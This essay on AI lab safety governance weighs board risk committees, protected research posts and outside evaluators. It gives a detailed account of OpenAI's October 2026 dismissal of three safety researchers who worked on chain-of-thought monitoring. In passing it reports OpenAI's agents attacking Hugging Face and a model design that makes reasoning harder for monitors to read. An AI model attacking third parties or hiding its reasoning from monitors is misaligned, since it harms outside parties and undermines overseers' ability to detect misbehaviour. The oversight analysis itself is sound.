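A second reform would have the head of safety research report to a board committee, which would decide on that person's appointment, pay and dismissal. The chief executive could then no longer remove the head for an unwelcome finding. Depending on the type of risk, 59–79% of the experts in Uuk and colleagues' survey agreed that structures such as board risk committees and chief risk officers would be effective. But Uuk and colleagues asked them to assume that the law required each measure and that companies carried it out well, and fewer than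 8% worked in industry. In practice, the committee might meet only every few months, and the head's staff would still need cooperation from the teams they criticise.

A lab can easily stop tying bonuses and promotions to release dates, but a researcher with shares would still gain from a successful launch. A company like Anthropic would have to replace roughly half of its safety staff's pay to compensate them entirely in cash, and some researchers would refuse because they expect the shares to rise. A cheaper option is to let safety staff sell their vested shares regularly, which would reduce their stake in any one release.

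Finally, a lab could create protected posts, similar to academic tenure. A researcher might have a five-year term during which only a panel independent of management could dismiss her, and only for listed reasons such as leaking secrets. The panel could examine the evidence when a company and an employee disagree about the real reason for a dismissal. But such a post would also protect poor researchers, and a manager who couldn't dismiss a critic might instead stop inviting her to meetings and cut off her access to data.

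Protected posts and publication rights work best together. The public gains little from a researcher's job security if she can't publish, or from her right to publish if the company can fire her for using it. Both would cost a lab much less than replacing equity with cash.

### Do outsiders misjudge systems they have not built?

People inside labs can object that independent researchers often don't understand what they are testing. An outsider who can't separate a closed model from the filters around it might praise a model that is safe only because of a filter, which the lab might later switch off. A company can also change a model without notice, so the results may be out of date by the time they are published.

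One of Dean's criticisms of Gebru's paper was that it overlooked recent technical progress, even though Gebru worked at Google. A researcher who has no contact with the people building the systems could miss much more. A mistaken alarm can also do harm, for instance by leading a lab to spend months on the wrong problem.

The people who build a model make mistakes, and they tend to make them in their own favour. Outsiders at METR noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a reassuring one, and METR and Redwood corrected OpenAI's explanation of why its agents attacked Hugging Face. Outsiders can also find some flaws without inside knowledge. Longpre and colleagues list outside research that found weaknesses in how models handle languages with little training data, which a lab's staff might overlook if few of them speak those languages.

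The objection is a good reason to let builders check a draft for errors, but not to let them decide whether it is published. A lab could have two weeks to comment, and the researcher could publish its reply alongside her findings. If she reported that monitors like the lab's tend to miss new tools, and the lab thought its monitor was an exception, it could run her test and publish the result.

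## The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI and how the routes depend on one another

A researcher at a lab may need outsiders to check her findings, and outside investigators need someone at the lab to explain its data. Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked closely with outsiders at OpenAI until the company dismissed them around 1 October 2026. The public evidence does not establish why. Whatever the reason, a dismissal like this can weaken whistleblowing, audits and independent research at once.

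### What the three researchers worked on

Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. People and monitoring software can read it for signs that a model is about to misbehave. In 2025, Balesni and Korbak led a paper urging AI companies to preserve this ability, and Wang was a co-author.

*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter Korbak, Wang and Balesni published after the dismissals, describes their jobs. Korbak studied how well people could monitor OpenAI's models, and he was METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni tested models for misaligned behaviour and helped investigate the attack. Wang co-led work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe. She also coined the term "pacing", which July's "Pacing the Frontier" letter adopted.

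Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* reports that OpenAI had recently changed its models' design so they could think longer before writing each piece of the chain of thought. This seems to make the models more capable, but it may leave a monitor with less to read.

The fullest account of what happened next is a *Wall Street Journal* report, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid such opaque designs. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which Balesni discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says that OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt, and that he then sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

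Greenblatt was also working for METR on the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak argued inside OpenAI that METR would not get enough access, while Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. Korbak wrote to Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

### From a leak inquiry to the dismissals

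On 1 September, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's model Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report "confused". Within weeks, OpenAI opened an investigation into the leak.

OpenAI's security staff called in several employees, including Korbak, Balesni and Wang, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. The investigators found that some of the three had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. About a week later, OpenAI summoned all three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to 1 October, the day OpenAI confirmed them to the press.

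On 8 October, the three published their letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee and two advisory groups. They denied being The Information's source and said their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. They also asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. The table lists the reasons they say they heard for their dismissals, from their statements to the *Journal* and their posts on X, which The Indian Express (2026) and Financial Express quoted.

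| | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and nobody told him which messages were at fault |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He had permission and never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Wang | Accessing an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked; she opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive |

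OpenAI replied on 9 October that its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and agreed with the researchers about keeping models monitorable. According to a report that KJZZ republished, OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluation group. It later told the *Journal* that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. It also said it had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox itself, which makes it harder to tell what she had done wrong.

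### What is agreed, disputed and unknown

Both sides agree that the dismissals followed an internal investigation, that Korbak's job included working with METR, and that all three researchers had raised safety concerns. They disagree about whether the researchers mishandled confidential information and whether their concerns influenced the decision to dismiss them. OpenAI has not said publicly what information it means, who received it, or what the further breach of trust was. Nobody has publicly identified The Information's source, and Greenblatt denies it was him.

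The podcaster Rob Wiblin argues that the reasons for the dismissals were probably a pretext, because they were weak and differed for each person even though OpenAI dismissed all three at the same time. But one investigation can uncover different violations by different people, and an employer might hold the dismissal meetings simultaneously so that nobody could warn the others.

OpenAI had tolerated considerable public criticism before the dismissals. 394 of its employees signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, by the researchers' own count. According to The Standard, Korbak posted on 11 September that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and "very happy" that he could say so. This makes it less likely that OpenAI dismissed him just for criticising it in public. But his arguments about METR's access, or Balesni's about model design, could still have made managers more willing to suspect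 them.

Balesni himself has suggested another possibility. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes him as partly hoping that the cause was "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". On that account, OpenAI sincerely but wrongly believed that the three had betrayed it.

### OpenAI's interest in secrecy

OpenAI had good reason to look for a leak. A competitor can copy a design idea after a single conversation, and the company can't take it back. Even Anthropic, which gave METR much wider access, withholds model architectures because it considers them especially likely to leak. The Free Press Journal reported that authorities had recently arrested a man for allegedly bugging sensitive meetings at OpenAI. In November, OpenAI alleged in court that Apple had obtained OpenAI's confidential hardware plans through an employee who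 spent six months at OpenAI and then returned to Apple, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets*.

Secrecy about this design might also make AI safer. Pachocki said he worried about starting an industry-wide race to build models that nobody can monitor. If rival labs learned that less readable reasoning makes a model stronger, some would probably copy the design, so leaking it as a warning could lead to more models that are hard to monitor.

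Disappearing messages left OpenAI unable to confirm what its staff had told an outsider who knew people at several labs. Korbak calls such messages a "basic security best practice", and they do protect people whose phones are stolen or hacked. But a company could reasonably discipline employees for discussing sensitive work on an unapproved app without keeping a record, even if it could not prove a leak.

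These interests justify strict rules and a serious investigation, but they are a weaker reason for refusing to tell the researchers in writing what they had done. The researchers already knew the information they had supposedly mishandled, so OpenAI could have given each of them a confidential explanation without revealing anything new to a competitor.

### Ordinary work, whistleblowing or a leak?

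On the public evidence, Korbak's conversations with METR were ordinary work, because OpenAI had appointed him to have them. He would have been blowing the whistle if he had told METR that OpenAI was hiding relevant records, and leaking if he had passed on anything that OpenAI had not cleared for METR. Sending cleared information over Signal would have broken a rule about communication channels but would not have been a leak.

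Greenblatt's two roles made the boundary easy to cross. He could see records of the attack as METR's contractor, but his campaigning against opaque designs presumably gave him no right to learn what OpenAI was building. A conversation about why the agents attacked Hugging Face could soon have turned to why their reasoning was hard to read.

Balesni came closest to whistleblowing when he discussed his proposal with a board member and an executive, because he was warning them about a danger that the company controlled and they could act on. If he removed the secrets from the proposal before sending it to Greenblatt, he was collaborating on industry policy. Wang opened an email by accident, which was not whistleblowing, and was not a leak either if she shared nothing. Representative Greg Casar said it looked as if OpenAI was "firing whistleblowers", according to Common Dreams. That description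 fits some of what the three did inside the company, but it remains unclear whether they lost their jobs because of it.

### Would any law protect them?

No American statute clearly protects a conversation with METR. SB 53's list of permitted recipients leaves out private evaluators, and the pending federal bill probably does too. If the researchers worked in California, they would have a better case based on the concerns they raised inside OpenAI, which SB 53 can protect. All three plausibly count as covered employees, because their jobs involved assessing or managing the risk of losing control of a model.

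They would still need reasonable cause to believe that a less readable chain of thought created a specific and substantial danger of a catastrophe. They could argue that OpenAI's own researchers had used chains of thought to investigate the Hugging Face attack, so losing them would make the next attack harder to detect or understand. But a court might see only a remote connection between that and a disaster on the scale that SB 53 requires. They could avoid that problem if they had reported a breach of OpenAI's published safety framework, but there is no public account of them doing so.

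They would then have to show that their concerns contributed to the dismissals, and OpenAI could still win with strong enough proof that it would have dismissed them anyway. Proof that one of them had leaked a secret design would probably be enough in that person's case, but proof that he had used Signal might not be, especially if colleagues had also used Signal and kept their jobs.

### What evidence would show a pretext

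OpenAI probably holds most of the evidence that could settle the matter:

- **How the inquiry began.** Its records should show why investigators suspected these three before they examined any phones.
- **How OpenAI treated others.** The investigators also interviewed other employees. If some of them had used disappearing messages with outsiders and kept their jobs, OpenAI would have to explain the difference.
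- **The rules at the time.** The policies and permissions in force in August would show whether the researchers broke a clear rule. They say OpenAI was still working out its procedures during the investigation.
- **Wang's requests.** Dated messages to the IT department would confirm or refute her account of the inbox.
- **The decision itself.** Messages between the people who approved the dismissals might show whether they discussed the researchers' safety advocacy.

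The Safety and Security Committee could ask an outside lawyer to read this material in confidence and publish only a conclusion. The researchers should help choose the lawyer, because a lawyer chosen by OpenAI alone would raise the same doubts as an auditor chosen by the lab being audited.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reported that Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman on 29 October. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They requested answers by 13 November, but OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply by early December.

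None of the three researchers appears to have sued by then either. California's lawsuit of 16 November centres on the agents' attacks, according to The Vanguard USA. Casar's group could not compel OpenAI to answer while Democrats were in the minority. Hendrix and Jackson (2026) point out in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* that the party gains the power to issue subpoenas when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. A committee that chose to pursue the dismissals could then demand the investigation file.

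### How one employer can weaken all three routes

The House Democrats also cited a *New York Times* report that, months before the attack on Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees told executives the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time.

An outside auditor who heard that warning could have tested the monitoring herself. But the employees would have had to tell her about it, and to know they could do so without losing their jobs. A researcher who understood how models misbehave and was free to speak openly would also have had to judge whether the gaps mattered.

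The dismissals could weaken each of these links. OpenAI dismissed the person who had helped METR understand its data and two other specialists in judging whether a model's reasoning can be trusted. Korbak told the *Journal* that his former colleagues were now afraid to raise concerns and to talk to outsiders. Wang feared that staff would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". Under the terms OpenAI agreed with Apollo in November, Apollo can also publish information from an employee only if the company confirms it or there is independent proof.

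This fear does not depend on who is right. Understanding AI notes that a company that had retaliated would have strong reasons to deny it, so OpenAI's denial can do little to reassure its staff. It is hard to measure how much they have held back. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, observed that people still at OpenAI had not commented on the dismissals. They may have been afraid, or may have thought it improper to discuss their colleagues' conduct in public.

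The researchers' worst fear has not come true. Korbak worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. Six weeks later, the company signed a new agreement with METR, though it was narrower than the one METR had proposed.

### An illustrative calculation of shared failure

Suppose, using invented figures, that whistleblowers catch 40% of serious harms, auditors 30% and independent researchers 20%. If the three routes fail independently, all three miss 33.6% of these harms (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8), so at least one catches about 66%.

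Now suppose that a shared cause, such as fear after a round of dismissals, sometimes disables all three routes at once, and that the rest of the time they work as before.

| How often the shared cause disables all three | Harms that at least one route catches |
|---|---|
| Never | 66% |
| 10% of the time | 60% |
| 25% of the time | 50% |
| 50% of the time | 33% |

If the shared cause operates a quarter of the time, the three routes together cannot catch more than 75% of harms, however good the auditors or hotlines become. If fear never silenced anyone completely but permanently halved each route's chance of success, the three together would catch only 39%.

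The original percentages might instead be long-run averages that already include the bad periods. If a shared cause disabled all three routes a quarter of the time, they would catch 53%, 40% and 27% of harms when they worked, and about 60% together over the whole period. Someone who assumed the routes were independent would calculate 66% from the same averages, and so would overestimate how well the system protects people.

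A weaker route can therefore be worth more than a stronger one if the employer cannot disable it. In the 25% case, a fourth route that caught 30% of harms but depended on the same employer would raise the total from 50% to 57%. One that caught 20% but kept working when the others failed would raise it to 60%. A regulator with power to demand records is closer to being independent of the lab than another evaluator invited by the lab, although the regulator may also need the lab's staff to say which records to demand.

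Labs can also make the shared cause less common. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for how staff may talk to auditors. A lab could go further and give both groups an approved messaging system that keeps every message. An outside body would hold the archive and open it only when someone makes a specific allegation. With such a system, OpenAI could have checked what Korbak told Greenblatt without asking for his phone, and Korbak could have used the archive to defend himself.
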